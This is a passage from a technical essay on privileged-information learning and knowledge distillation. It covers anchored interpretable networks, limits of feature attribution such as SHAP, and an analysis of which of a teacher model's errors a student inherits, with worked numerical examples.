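The minimum is at h(x) = ḡ(x). A flexible student trained on the teacher alone therefore learns the average of the teacher's output given the student's own inputs. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves the same result for language models. It also shows that the divergence training cannot remove equals the information the teacher's answers carry about x* beyond what x reveals.

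To see when this helps, suppose there are 100 kinds of biopsy image, with ten labelled cases of each. The chance of cancer is 90% if the report is positive and 10% if it is negative, whatever the image looks like.

Suppose first that the image fully determines the report, with 50 kinds of image always getting a positive report and the other 50 always getting a negative one. A student trained on labels alone must estimate 100 probabilities from ten cases each, with a standard error of 0.095. The teacher estimates only two probabilities from 500 cases each, with a standard error of 0.013. A student that copies the teacher gets this smaller error for every kind of image. The gain comes from the teacher's simplicity, which is possible because the report shows which cases can be pooled.

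Suppose that the report depends on a second tissue sample that the image does not show, and that half the reports are positive for every kind of image. The teacher is still right 90% of the time. But the student's average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for every image, so it can be right only half the time. The leftover divergence is 0.37 per case. Training on true labels would give the same 0.5, because the image contains no information about the outcome.

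Most real cases lie between these two. If 80% of the reports on one kind of image are positive, the student's prediction settles at 0.74. An estimate of this value from ten true labels would have a standard error of 0.14, compared with 0.10 from ten soft labels from an accurate teacher. The soft labels don't change the value the prediction settles at, but they are less noisy because they exclude the randomness in whether a patient with a given report has cancer.

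A teacher that sees only x* can also mislead a student that has information the teacher lacks. Suppose that among patients with the same report, the risk is 40% for the young and 60% for the old. The teacher does not see age and predicts 50% for both groups. The teacher is calibrated, but a student that sees age and learns only from this teacher will also predict 50% for both. Training the teacher on x and x* together avoids this problem.

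The teacher's success rate can be a very poor guide to how much the student will learn. *PAST* (2026) includes a proof based on a task where a model must produce a string of T identical binary digits. The student picks digits at random and succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or 0.2% for ten digits. The teacher knows the last digit of the student's attempt and repeats it at every position, so it always succeeds. But that last digit can't be predicted from the digits the student has produced so far. Averaged over its two possible values, the teacher gives each digit a probability of ½ at every position. The student already does the same, so training changes nothing.

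### When the student also sees the anchor's inputs

An anchor built on a few inputs chosen by experts resembles the teacher in Vapnik's case because it is simple, its inputs are informative and its student is more flexible. The two differ if the student also sees those inputs, as the myeloma network saw age and LDH. Then x* is part of x, so the average of the anchor's output given x is the anchor's output itself, and the anchor has no information about an individual patient that the student lacks. It contributes only a selection of inputs and a simple way of combining them.

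A student also copies an anchor's errors more easily than a privileged teacher's. If a privileged teacher's estimate is 10 points too high for half the patients with the same image and 10 points too low for the other half, the errors cancel in the student's average. If an anchor is 10 points too high for everyone of a given age and LDH, a student trained only on the anchor learns the full error. An anchor that used the patient's response to the first three months of treatment would be privileged in Vapnik's sense.

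### Where privileged information helped

Lopez-Paz and colleagues began with four artificial tests. The student was a logistic regression with 50 inputs, trained on 200 cases with w = 1 and tested on 10,000. The table gives average accuracy over 100 repetitions:

| What the teacher saw | Teacher | Student from labels | Student from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each case's exact distance from the true boundary, where the labels had random errors | 96% | 88% | 95% |
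| The inputs without measurement noise | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| Only the three inputs that determined the label | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| Three relevant inputs, different for every case | 96% | 55% | 56% |

The averaging result explains this pattern. In the first and third tests, the student could compute what the teacher saw from its own 50 inputs. In the second, noise hid part of it. Because the noise was as large as the signal, even a student with unlimited data could have reached only 75%. The gain observed in that test was not statistically significant. In the fourth, the student had no information about which three inputs mattered. The third test is the closest to an ordinary anchor, since the student also saw the three relevant inputs and its gain came from their selection.

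The researchers then used real data. On handwritten digits, the teacher saw images of 28 × 28 pixels and the student saw 7 × 7 versions. Distillation improved accuracy with 300 and 500 training images, and the benefit shrank as the number grew. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the teacher saw clean images and the student saw noisy ones. Soft labels for the 300 labelled images did not help, but soft labels for all 50,000 training images did, and much of that benefit came from using the teacher to label additional images. The final test used the forces in a robot arm's seven joints. The teacher predicted each force from the other six, and the student matched the teacher's accuracy at a suitable temperature.

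### The dispute over the gains

Provodin and colleagues reran these experiments and concluded that the gains had other causes or disappeared under fairer conditions. With more training cases, students that used labels alone caught up in both of the successful artificial tests:

| Training cases | Exact distance: labels only | Exact distance: with teacher | Three inputs: labels only | Three inputs: with teacher |
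|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 95% | 84% | 96% |
| 500 | 92% | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| 5,000 | – | – | 97% | 97% |

The original experiment on handwritten digits stopped after 50 passes through the data, and the advantage disappeared when all the models trained for longer. The robot-arm result was an artefact of the original code, which divided the teacher's predictions by the temperature, so a high temperature pushed the student's targets towards zero. When Provodin and colleagues replaced every target with zero, the student did as well as it ever had with a teacher.

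They found something similar in TRAM, a method in which a network with privileged information and one without it share their early layers. In an artificial test, feeding TRAM zeros in place of the privileged information gave identical results, so the benefit came from the network's design. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014) had earlier raised a related doubt about SVM+ in *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM*. They found that with plenty of validation data, a support vector machine without privileged information could learn how much weight to give each training example and outperform SVM+ on handwritten digits.

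Finally, Provodin and colleagues tried four real datasets. For the first two, the score is AUC rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and for the others it is accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Teacher | Labels only | Generalized distillation | TRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a shopper buy? (clicks privileged) | 73.23 | 63.13 | 62.88 | 62.89 |
| Heart disease (age, income and similar data privileged) | 67.38 | 61.64 | 61.11 | 61.62 |
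| Is an asteroid hazardous? | 91.35 | 90.28 | 90.29 | 90.26 |
| Smoking and drinking | 73.08 | 69.05 | 69.09 | 66.54 |

The privileged information helped the teacher on all four datasets, but none of the students improved. This is strong evidence that a better teacher does not always produce a better student. It is weaker evidence about small datasets, because all four were large (three had between about 90,000 and 900,000 cases), and with so many labels a teacher has little noise left to remove. Provodin and colleagues accept that privileged information helps in small, stylised examples, but say that nobody has shown the same in realistic ones.

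Even with little data, distillation may not help the student. Calculations for a linear model whose ordinary and privileged inputs are independent show that distillation without unlabelled cases slightly increases the student's error. With ten inputs of each kind and 100 cases, the part of the error due to noisy labels rises by about 13%, because the teacher learns from the same noisy labels and has more coefficients to estimate.

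*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer by separating the *potential* of privileged information (how much better a model would be if it could keep using it) from its *realization* in the finished student. In this framework, a large potential is necessary for a gain but does not guarantee one. In the shopping data, the potential was about ten points and the students realized none of it.

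*Toward Privileged Foundation Models* by Ding and Akoglu (2026) reports a more favourable case. They trained a network on thousands of synthetic tables to make predictions for a new table without further training. Because they had generated the tables, they could show the network a description of the process behind each one. The network also learned to reconstruct this description from the visible data, and during training its reconstruction gradually replaced the true description. The network learned faster and reached a lower final loss than one trained without the extra information. Some of that information, such as column averages, remained available after training, so not all of the gain came from privileged information. The rest of the information was at least partly predictable from the table, which is the condition under which transfer can work.

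### Privileged context in language models

A language model can be its own privileged teacher. Researchers put a hint or a worked solution into the prompt of one copy and train another copy, without the hint, to behave in the same way. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) used the actions of a larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, as hints for travel planning and customer service in a shop. They combined this with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, succeeded on new tasks:

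| Training | Travel planning | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Imitating DeepSeek's actions, then reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 23.5% |
| Imitating its actions and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| Staying close to the privileged teacher on the student's own attempts | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| Learning from the privileged teacher's attempts (three versions) | 40.7–44.1% | 29.7–31.1% |

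The third row is the fairest comparison, because that model also learned from DeepSeek's actions. Models that learned from the privileged teacher's attempts scored at least 9 points higher than it on travel planning and 6 points higher on customer service. The averaging result does not rule out these gains, because the students also learned from rewards. The hints led the model to successes it would otherwise seldom have reached, and it could then learn from those successes. Students that learned from the teacher's attempts tended to have lower final scores when the hint had changed the teacher's initial behaviour more.

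That study had no control with a useless hint. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) included one, using mathematics problems and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The teacher reasoned at length while the student answered directly during training, so the two differed even without a hint. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points with no hint, by 1.7 with the answer to a different problem, by 2.4 with the correct answer and by 3.1 with a polished solution. The 1.3-point difference between the polished solution and no hint was not statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of hint tested. Most of Qwen's gain therefore came from something other than the privileged information, much as Provodin and colleagues had found with older methods. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, a full worked solution did add 2 points midway through training.

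Hossain and colleagues tested where seeing the reference solution gives a teacher an advantage. They cut off Qwen3-1.7B's attempts partway and let the model continue with or without the solution. On attempts that had originally failed, it reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. On attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher has the largest advantage when it relies on information the student cannot see, and the student is least able to follow it in those cases.

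They therefore trained only on attempts that reached the correct answer, and replaced the reference solution with another of the model's own attempts, usually one that had not reached that answer. For Qwen3-8B, the average gain on three mathematics competitions rose from 0.1 to 3.2 points. Recoverable guidance may not fully explain the improvement. In the smaller models they examined, more than 60% of attempts had hit the length limit before giving any answer, so training on successful attempts also taught the model to finish within the limit.

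## Whether the complex model becomes easier to interpret

Rachidi and colleagues call their anchored networks "interpretable by design". This could mean that a network's outputs resemble those of a readable model, that the network relies on the same inputs, or that a person can predict and explain what it does. One of these claims can be true while another is false, so each needs its own test.

Resemblance is the easiest to check, because researchers only need to compare the two models' outputs on new cases. To test reliance, they need to change the inputs. For the myeloma network, they could keep a patient's age and LDH fixed, replace all the other values with another patient's, and record how much the predicted risk changes. If it hardly changes over many such swaps, the network depends mainly on age and LDH. Kodialam and colleagues matched units in their network to their regression's inputs,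 but this is weaker evidence of reliance, because a network can carry information that barely affects its output.

Testing whether the complex model is easier for people to interpret requires human participants. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the original output, then predicts the model's output for a changed input. Such studies are hard to run at scale, so researchers have started to use language models in place of the human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these language models can reach the right answer without using the explanation.

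### What an agreement rate leaves out

A network that agrees with its anchor on 95% of cases may be easy or hard to describe, depending on where the two disagree. Suppose an anchor predicts death for every patient over 70 and survival for everyone else, and a network gives the same answer for 950 of 1,000 patients. If the other 50 are exactly the younger patients with kidney failure, "over 70 or kidney failure" describes the network perfectly. If they are scattered across all ages, and each prediction depends on small differences in a dozen blood measurements, nobody could say in advance which patients they are.

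Those 50 patients also account for the whole difference in accuracy between the two models. If the anchor is correct for 700 patients and the network for 730, the network must be correct for 40 of the 50 and the anchor for 10, because the models are right or wrong together on all the others. So the anchor cannot explain the predictions that justify using the network. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a related problem with linear models fitted to the outputs of neural networks. In several tasks the linear model matched the network closely but predicted the real outcomes less accurately than the network did, and sometimes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

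High agreement means even less when the outcome is rare. Two models that each flag 25 of 1,000 patients, with no overlap, still agree on 95% of the patients. Average agreement can also hide differences between groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured how well readable models reproduced the predictions of complex ones, and found gaps of up to 13.5% between subgroups and the average. The subgroup whose predictions were reproduced least well was not always a minority.

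Even a network that closely agrees with its anchor can also differ from it on the direction of an effect. If their predictions stay within two percentage points of each other everywhere, a higher LDH can still slightly lower the network's predicted risk while slightly raising the anchor's. Someone using the anchor to work out how LDH affects the network's estimate could then get the direction wrong.

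### Measuring what the user cannot predict

Explainable empirical risk minimization, the framework behind the myeloma penalty, starts from the user. Zhang and colleagues give every training case a *user signal* u, which represents what a particular person already knows or notices about it. This could be a survey answer or the presence of a word that the person associates with hate speech. The uncertainty that remains about the model's prediction ŷ is the *conditional entropy*

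H(h|u) = −E[log p(ŷ|u)]

where p(ŷ|u) is the probability of that prediction among cases with the same signal, and E is the average over cases. Explainability is a constant minus this entropy, and training minimises

average loss + λ · Ĥ(h|u)

where Ĥ is an estimate of the entropy and λ plays the role of α.

With logarithms to base 2, uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. In the example with scattered disagreements, suppose the network disagrees with the anchor for 5% of patients over 70 and 5% of the rest. A user who knows only the anchor's prediction then has 0.29 bits of uncertainty per patient. In the kidney-failure example, a user who knows each patient's age and kidney status has no uncertainty.

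This measure rewards predictability, whether or not the predictions match what the user expects. A model that gives everyone the same answer has zero entropy, and so does one that always gives the opposite of the user's guess. Only the loss on the true labels counts against such models. For linear regression with normally distributed data, Zhang and colleagues replace the entropy with

min_a average of (ŷ − a·u)²

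the squared distance between the predictions and the best-fitting multiple of the user's signal. If u were an anchor's prediction, this would resemble an ordinary anchor penalty, except that a can take any value. The penalty used in the myeloma study is stricter, because it pulls the network towards the anchor's actual probabilities.

Making the model easier to interpret can reduce its accuracy. In a test on Finnish weather data, the researchers predicted each day's maximum temperature from its minimum, using the true maximum with random errors added as the user signal. A tighter limit on uncertainty reduced the weight on the model's input, which increased its error.

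Their main experiment used tweets that people had rated as hate speech, offensive or neither. A decision tree had to separate the acceptable tweets from the rest. The user signal was whether a tweet contained at least one of the five most frequent words in unacceptable tweets. The tree checked this first and could then apply at most two more yes-or-no tests to the words in the tweet. Each test can add at most one bit of uncertainty, so the researchers treated the two extra tests as a two-bit limit. The tree classified 92.9% of the held-out tweets correctly.

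This shows that a short tree can do the task, but it gives little evidence about whether the tree can be explained to people. The five words came from the labelled data, and no person tried to predict the tree's answers. The two-bit limit also did not restrict entropy, because the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction can never exceed one bit. The tree stayed readable because its depth was restricted, and the resulting loss in accuracy is unknown because there was no unrestricted tree for comparison.

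### Networks that a short tree can approximate

A network can also learn to be simple without imitating any fixed anchor. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) introduced *tree regularization*, which works as follows:

1. Fit a decision tree to the network's own yes-or-no predictions.
2. Count how many questions the tree asks, on average, to reach an answer.
3. Add a multiple of this average path length to the network's loss.

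The path length does not change smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient-based training cannot use it directly. A second, small network learns to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and training uses the gradient of that estimate.

The researchers compared tree regularization with standard penalties on the size of a network's weights, using data from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 53,236 people with HIV, and recordings of speech. Among networks approximated by trees of similar path length, tree regularization raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.10 on the sepsis task and by 0.03 to 0.15 when predicting low CD4 immune cell counts in people with HIV. Decision trees trained directly on the data were usually less accurate at the same path length.

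Although the networks were trained to resemble short trees, the trees agreed with them on only 81% to 93% of test cases. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, consider perfect agreement undesirable in a sense, because they want the network to handle cases that a simple tree cannot. They also warn that a tree short enough for people to follow may not reach 95% agreement. To address this, they let experts divide the cases into regions, such as surgical and other intensive-care patients, and penalise the region that needs the longest tree, so that people get a separate short tree for each region.

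The method also works with an additive correction. The researchers combined a network with a *hidden Markov model*, which sorts each hour of a patient's stay into one of a few states that people can inspect. They penalised the path length of the network's contribution. The combination predicted the need for mechanical ventilation with an AUC of 0.88 and an average path length of 28, compared with a path length of 60 for a network alone. Unlike a cap, which limits the size of the correction, the penalty controls its complexity.

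There is less evidence about whether people understand the trees. A sepsis specialist who examined them found the one for ventilation sensible, because it used measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one, which prompted ideas about variables missing from the data. But this tree agreed with the network only 81% of the time, so some of its strange branches may not reflect the network. The study had no controlled test with users. Paths of up to 25 questions counted as short enough to follow by hand, which may be optimistic.

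### Networks that are nearly linear around each case

*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) uses a different idea of simplicity. Its method, *explanation-based optimization*, adds random noise to the inputs of each training case to generate nearby cases, fits a linear model to the network's predictions for them, and penalises the squared error of the fit. Each training case can have its own linear model, so the network as a whole can still be complex.

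To evaluate the result, the researchers used LIME, a standard tool that explains a prediction by fitting a linear model around it. The table gives mean squared errors, on a scale where each outcome has a variance of 1:

| Task | Network's prediction error: ordinary → penalised | LIME's error in matching the network: ordinary → penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy of cars | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.041 → 0.011 |
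| House prices | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 |
| Quality of red wine | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.0025 |
| Release year of songs | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 |

The penalty made the explanations much more accurate with almost no increase in prediction error. In predicting hospital deaths, it improved the measures of explanation quality by at least half and left predictive accuracy unchanged.

Plumb and colleagues then tested the explanations on people. Participants had to raise a model's predicted house price into a target range by changing one input at a time. After every change, they saw a new explanation of how much each input should matter. The researchers recruited 60 people and excluded six whose extreme step counts suggested random clicking. The other 54 needed an average of 8.00 steps with the penalised network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. When asked which explanations were more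 useful, 28 chose the penalised network's, 11 chose the ordinary network's and 15 had no preference.

This is direct evidence that a training penalty can make a complex model easier for people to use, but it concerns a narrow skill. The interface hid the names of the inputs and gave a new explanation at every step, so participants never had to predict the network's behaviour from a general understanding of it. Some who preferred the ordinary network seem to have benefited from its erratic behaviour, which could move the price into the target range by accident.

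The two penalties can also conflict. A short tree changes its prediction abruptly at a threshold, and a linear model fits that jump badly. Plumb and colleagues point out that tools like LIME therefore explain small trees poorly. A network that is simple by one measure may be hard to explain by another, so the training penalty needs to match the kind of explanation people will receive.

### Feature rankings as evidence

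The main evidence that anchored networks are interpretable has been a shift in feature rankings, as when SHAP values ranked age and LDH first in the myeloma study. The penalty produces this shift almost automatically, so it remains unclear whether anyone can predict the network's outputs. *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (Fouladi and Rahmani, 2026) makes the ranking itself a training target. Experts state which inputs should matter more than others, and the loss penalises a network whose measured importances break that order. Because the network is trained to match the order, a correct order in the finished network is no more independent as evidence than a low training loss.

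SHAP values can also mislead about how a model behaves. When a model adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's SHAP value is its effect at the patient's value minus its average effect over all patients. If being 70 adds 10 percentage points more to the predicted risk than age adds on average, age's SHAP value is +10 whether the risk is rising or falling at that age. If the effect at 70 equals the average, the SHAP value is zero, even if one more year would change the prediction sharply.

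Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers methods that, like SHAP, satisfy two conditions. The values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and inputs that do not interact must get the values they would have on their own. For models as flexible as typical neural networks, users of such methods cannot in general do better than random guessing about how the output responds to a change in one input. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not apply to linear models, but the researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend stating the exact question and then running the model many times with the relevant input changed. A ranking based on the average size of SHAP values does not show the direction of an input's effect.

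Correlated inputs cause another problem, because two networks can be equally accurate while relying on different members of a correlated pair. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no importance ranking of such inputs can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every input in order. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They suggest averaging each input's importance over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order is unclear.

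An anchor could make rankings look more stable without solving this problem. If two blood measurements carry nearly the same information and the anchor uses one of them, the penalty will favour that one every time the network is retrained. The stable ranking would then reflect the anchor builder's choice, which may have been arbitrary.

Agreement between attribution methods does not reliably show that they are correct. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied three methods to internal features of a language model. In one part of the model, the methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly to the effects of intervening on the features. The study covers only one model and one task. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives constructed examples in which SHAP ranks irrelevant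 inputs above relevant ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that such faults are hard to detect in practice because there is no known correct attribution to compare against.

### Are anchored models "interpretable by design"?

The phrase can be defended because the anchor shapes the network during training, whereas a post-hoc explanation can only describe the network that training produced. Many networks can fit the same data about equally well, and a penalty can favour one that stays closer to a readable model. Users can also see the anchor's prediction beside the network's for every patient, so they know when the two differ and by how much. The experiment by Plumb and colleagues also suggests that optimising a mathematical proxy for interpretability can help people.

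One argument against greater interpretability is that the penalty still allows large departures from the regression for individual patients, and the anchor doesn't explain them. Raising α shrinks these departures, but it also removes the network's advantage over the regression. An anchored network also doesn't meet the usual definition of an intrinsically interpretable model, because a separate model is used to explain it, which is the practice Rudin objects to.

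The objections are stronger against the penalty than against a capped correction to a frozen anchor, where every departure from the anchor is limited and visible. It is more accurate to describe a penalised network as "trained to stay close to an interpretable model" than as interpretable.

A stronger description would need a study with users, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) offers a suitable design. Participants used explanations to predict an AI system's hidden classifications, and later tried to put the system's rule into words. The two classes were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. A similar study could give clinicians the anchor and ask them to predict the anchored network, with an unanchored network for comparison. Scores would depend heavily on the choice of cases. If the network and anchor agree on 95% of patients, a clinician who only applies the anchor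 will score 95% on a random sample. If half the sample comes from the disagreements, the same clinician will score 50%, and a higher score would require understanding where the network departs from the anchor.

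## Which of the teacher's errors the student inherits

If a teacher's estimate for a patient is 10 percentage points too high, a student trained on that estimate may end up 10 points too high, 3 points too high or exactly right. The simplest case to analyse is a student trained only on the teacher's outputs. Without true labels, any improvement on the teacher must come from the student's own limits or the way it trains.

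### The part of the error a student can express

Let f be the true function, such as each patient's true risk, and let g = f + e be the teacher's prediction, where e is the teacher's error. Let ‖e‖² be the average of e² over all cases. Suppose the functions a student can express form a set S that contains all sums and multiples of its members, as they do for a linear model. With squared loss and unlimited cases labelled by the teacher, training finds the member of S closest to g, which is called the *projection* of g onto S and written Pg.

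Projection splits any function h into a part Ph that the student can express and a remainder h − Ph that it cannot. The average product of the remainder with any member of S is zero. Projection also preserves sums, so Pg = Pf + Pe, and the student's error is

Pg − f = Pe − (f − Pf)

Here Pe belongs to S and f − Pf is a remainder, so their average product is zero and their squared sizes simply add:

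‖Pg − f‖² = ‖f − Pf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

The student's squared error is the sum of the squared sizes of two components, the part of the true function that the student cannot represent and the part of the teacher's error that it can represent.

In the earlier example, patients with low, medium and high blood levels of a substance have risks of 40%, 10% and 40%. Suppose a student must give the low and high groups the same prediction but has no other constraints. If its teacher predicts 50%, 10% and 30%, the student averages the 50 and the 30 and predicts the true risks of 40%, 10% and 40%. If the teacher predicts 50%, 10% and 50%, the student copies these predictions, including the errors. Both teachers have the same root-mean-square error of 8.2 points.

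Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases in which the teacher's average squared error is 5. One pattern of errors contributes 4 and another contributes 1, and the student can express only one of the two patterns. The part of the truth that the student cannot express adds 2 to its own error. The student's squared error is therefore 2 + 1 = 3, better than the teacher's, if it can express only the smaller pattern, and 2 + 4 = 6, worse than the teacher's, if it can express only the larger one.

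A teacher's accuracy is an unreliable guide to how useful it will be to a restricted student. In the blood-test example, a teacher that predicts 46%, 10% and 46% has an error of only 4.9 points, but the student inherits all of that error. The student would do better with the less accurate teacher that predicts 50%, 10% and 30%. Li and Cai prove that when several teachers are averaged, choosing the weights that minimise the average's own error can leave the student with an avoidable error arbitrarily many times larger than the best weights would. In their simulations, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all patterns and 0.34 when they were not.

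Unlabelled cases cannot show whether the student or its teacher is more accurate. Suppose the teacher predicts risks of 50%, 10% and 30% for three cases, and the student predicts 40%, 10% and 40%. If the student's predictions match the true risks, it has corrected the teacher's errors, but if the teacher's match, the student has introduced errors of its own. Both models' predictions are the same either way, so true labels are needed to determine which has happened.

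The number of labels needed may be modest, because choosing weights for m teachers involves at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. For yes-or-no outcomes and n true labels, Li and Cai derive an upper bound of (m − 1)/n on the expected excess squared error. With three teachers, the bound is 0.02 for 100 labels and 0.002 for 1,000. It assumes that unlabelled cases are plentiful enough to treat the averages of the models' predictions as known. The theory also requires squared loss and a single linear learning rule for all the teachers, and Li and Cai's experiments use only synthetic data.

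### A flexible student copies the whole error

The student of an anchor is usually much less restricted. If it can express every function that the anchor can, and the truth as well, then Pf = f and Pe = e. The identity reduces to

‖Pg − f‖² = ‖e‖²

so a fully trained student has exactly the anchor's error. This conclusion also holds for cross-entropy and for nonlinear students, as long as they can express g exactly. The wide network of Kodialam and colleagues comes close to this situation.

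A larger student therefore gains nothing from its size if it trains to the end on unlimited outputs from an anchor, because its size makes it better at copying. To benefit, it needs true labels to pull it away from the anchor, or early stopping, regularization or a limited supply of teacher-labelled cases to keep it from copying fully. Under a fixed penalty, true labels remove only a constant share of the error.

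A student's regularization can accidentally cancel the teacher's error. Li and Cai give the example of a student whose regularization halves every prediction the teacher makes. If the truth is 1, the student is right when the teacher wrongly predicts 2, but predicts 0.5 when the teacher is right. For learning rules like this, the student's error contains an extra term that depends on whether the teacher's error and the student's bias point in the same direction. Li and Cai prove that this term is zero for every possible truth and teacher only when the learning rule is a projection.

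A teacher can also pass on the benefits of its regularization. Saglietti and Zdeborová (2020), in *Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation*, analysed a linear classifier for two overlapping clusters of points. The student could train only a fraction of the teacher's weights and had no regularization of its own, but still acquired the stability of a well-regularized teacher. It did no better than a student with directly tuned regularization, and the teacher's quality limited how well it could perform.

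### Random and structural error

An anchor's *structural error* is the difference between the truth and the average prediction it would make if it were refitted on many different samples of patients. Its *random error* is the difference between that average and the prediction of the anchor in use. Fitting the anchor to more patients shrinks the random error, but structural error from misspecification remains, as with the regression that predicted 30% for everybody.

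Anchors have few coefficients, which keeps their random error fairly small. The myeloma regression has three, fitted to 122 patients. By the standard approximation, random error adds at most about 0.25 × 3/122 to its average squared error, and the square root of that is 8 percentage points. With 1,220 patients it would fall to 2.5 points. The random error is the difference between two smooth functions of age and lactate dehydrogenase, so it is as simple as the anchor and a flexible student can easily copy it.

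The distinction matters for *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a student trained on a weaker teacher's labels becomes more accurate than that teacher. Earlier theory linked this gain to disagreement between the student and the teacher. If a projecting student can express the truth, its squared error is lower than the teacher's by ‖e − Pe‖², which is also the squared distance between the two, so in this special case a larger mimicry error means a larger improvement. The student that turned 50%, 10% and 30% into 40%, 10% and 40% is an example.

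Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, extend the result to other losses, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and drop the assumption that the student can express the truth. Averaged over the randomness in training both models, their inequality is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − mimicry error + ε

The correction ε is zero when the student matches the average of all the teachers that could have led to that student. Such a student inherits any error those teachers share, including the structural error, but not the peculiarities of its own teacher. A student that disagrees with its teacher is not necessarily better, because a badly trained student also disagrees, and its ε is large.

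The formula is of little use for a single fixed anchor. There is only one possible teacher, so ε is guaranteed to be zero only if the student copies the anchor exactly, and then the mimicry error is also zero.

### When the teacher lacks a factor

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) isolates structural error in a mathematical model where the truth, the teacher and the student are all two-layer networks that sum the outputs of their hidden units. The truth depends on three hidden factors in the inputs. The teacher has the same design but lacks the third factor, and a number δ sets how strongly that factor affects the truth.

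As δ grows, the student's training and its mimicry error do not change, because neither the teacher nor its labels depend on δ. But the true error rises steadily. Hara and Hino prove that in complex cases it rises at a rate roughly proportional to the number of hidden units in the truth, since the missing factor affects every unit.

They solved the equations numerically for truths with 2 to 12 hidden units and students with 1 to 8. Mimicry error reached about 0.34 for the smallest student with the most complex teacher and fell to about 0.09 for large students. At δ = 0, the true error equalled the mimicry error everywhere. At δ = 0.15 and 12 hidden units, the true error was about 0.27 higher than the mimicry error, and a larger student hardly narrowed the gap. Judged by mimicry error alone, training would have looked equally successful in both cases.

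An identity explains the gap. Writing the student's true error as (truth − teacher) + (teacher − student) and squaring gives

true error² − mimicry error² = teacher's error² + 2 · average[(truth − teacher)(teacher − student)]

where each squared error is an average over cases. If the student copies perfectly, the last term is zero and the gap equals the teacher's own squared error. If the student departs from the teacher in the direction of the truth, the last term is negative. For the teacher that predicted 50%, 10% and 30%, the two sides are 0 − 67 and 67 − 133, so the student's departures were all corrections.

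Even at δ = 0 the teacher was imperfect, because individual components of its hidden units differed at random from those of the truth. The gap was still zero because the student did not reproduce these differences. This is partly an assumption, since the simplified equations do not let the student pick them up. Hara and Hino contrast their findings with older linear models in which a teacher's faults were pure noise or drift, and a student with a suitable learning rate could beat its teacher.

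The exact results assume squared error, normally distributed inputs, a very large number of inputs and this particular network design. They also assume that the missing factor is independent of everything the teacher uses, but in medicine a variable missing from an anchor is often correlated with one that the anchor contains.

Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. The best fit for an anchor without x₂ is 1.6x₁, because x₁ partly predicts the missing input. Its mean squared error is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. A student that sees both inputs but is trained only on this anchor's predictions learns a weight of 1.6 on x₁ and 0 on x₂. Its mimicry error is zero, but it has inherited the anchor's faults, so it also ignores x₂ and exaggerates the effect of x₁.

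### Filtering out a teacher's noise

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, prove a general version of this for linear regression. If the student can represent part of the true function that its teacher cannot, then even with infinite data and the best possible version of that teacher, the student does worse than it would with true labels. The extra squared error equals the size of that part, which is 0.64 in the example with x₁ and x₂. Wu and colleagues halve squared errors by convention, so they would write 0.32.

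Random error behaves differently because students learn some patterns sooner than others. Suppose a linear student starts with all its weights at zero and trains in very small steps. Along a pattern of variation in the inputs with variance λ, the share of the teacher's output that it has copied after time t is

1 − e^(−λt)

By t = 5, the student has learned 99% of what the teacher's labels contain about a strong pattern with λ = 1, but only 5% of what they contain about a weak one with λ = 0.01. By t = 500, both shares are above 99%. A student that stops at t = 5 therefore copies little of any noise in the weak pattern.

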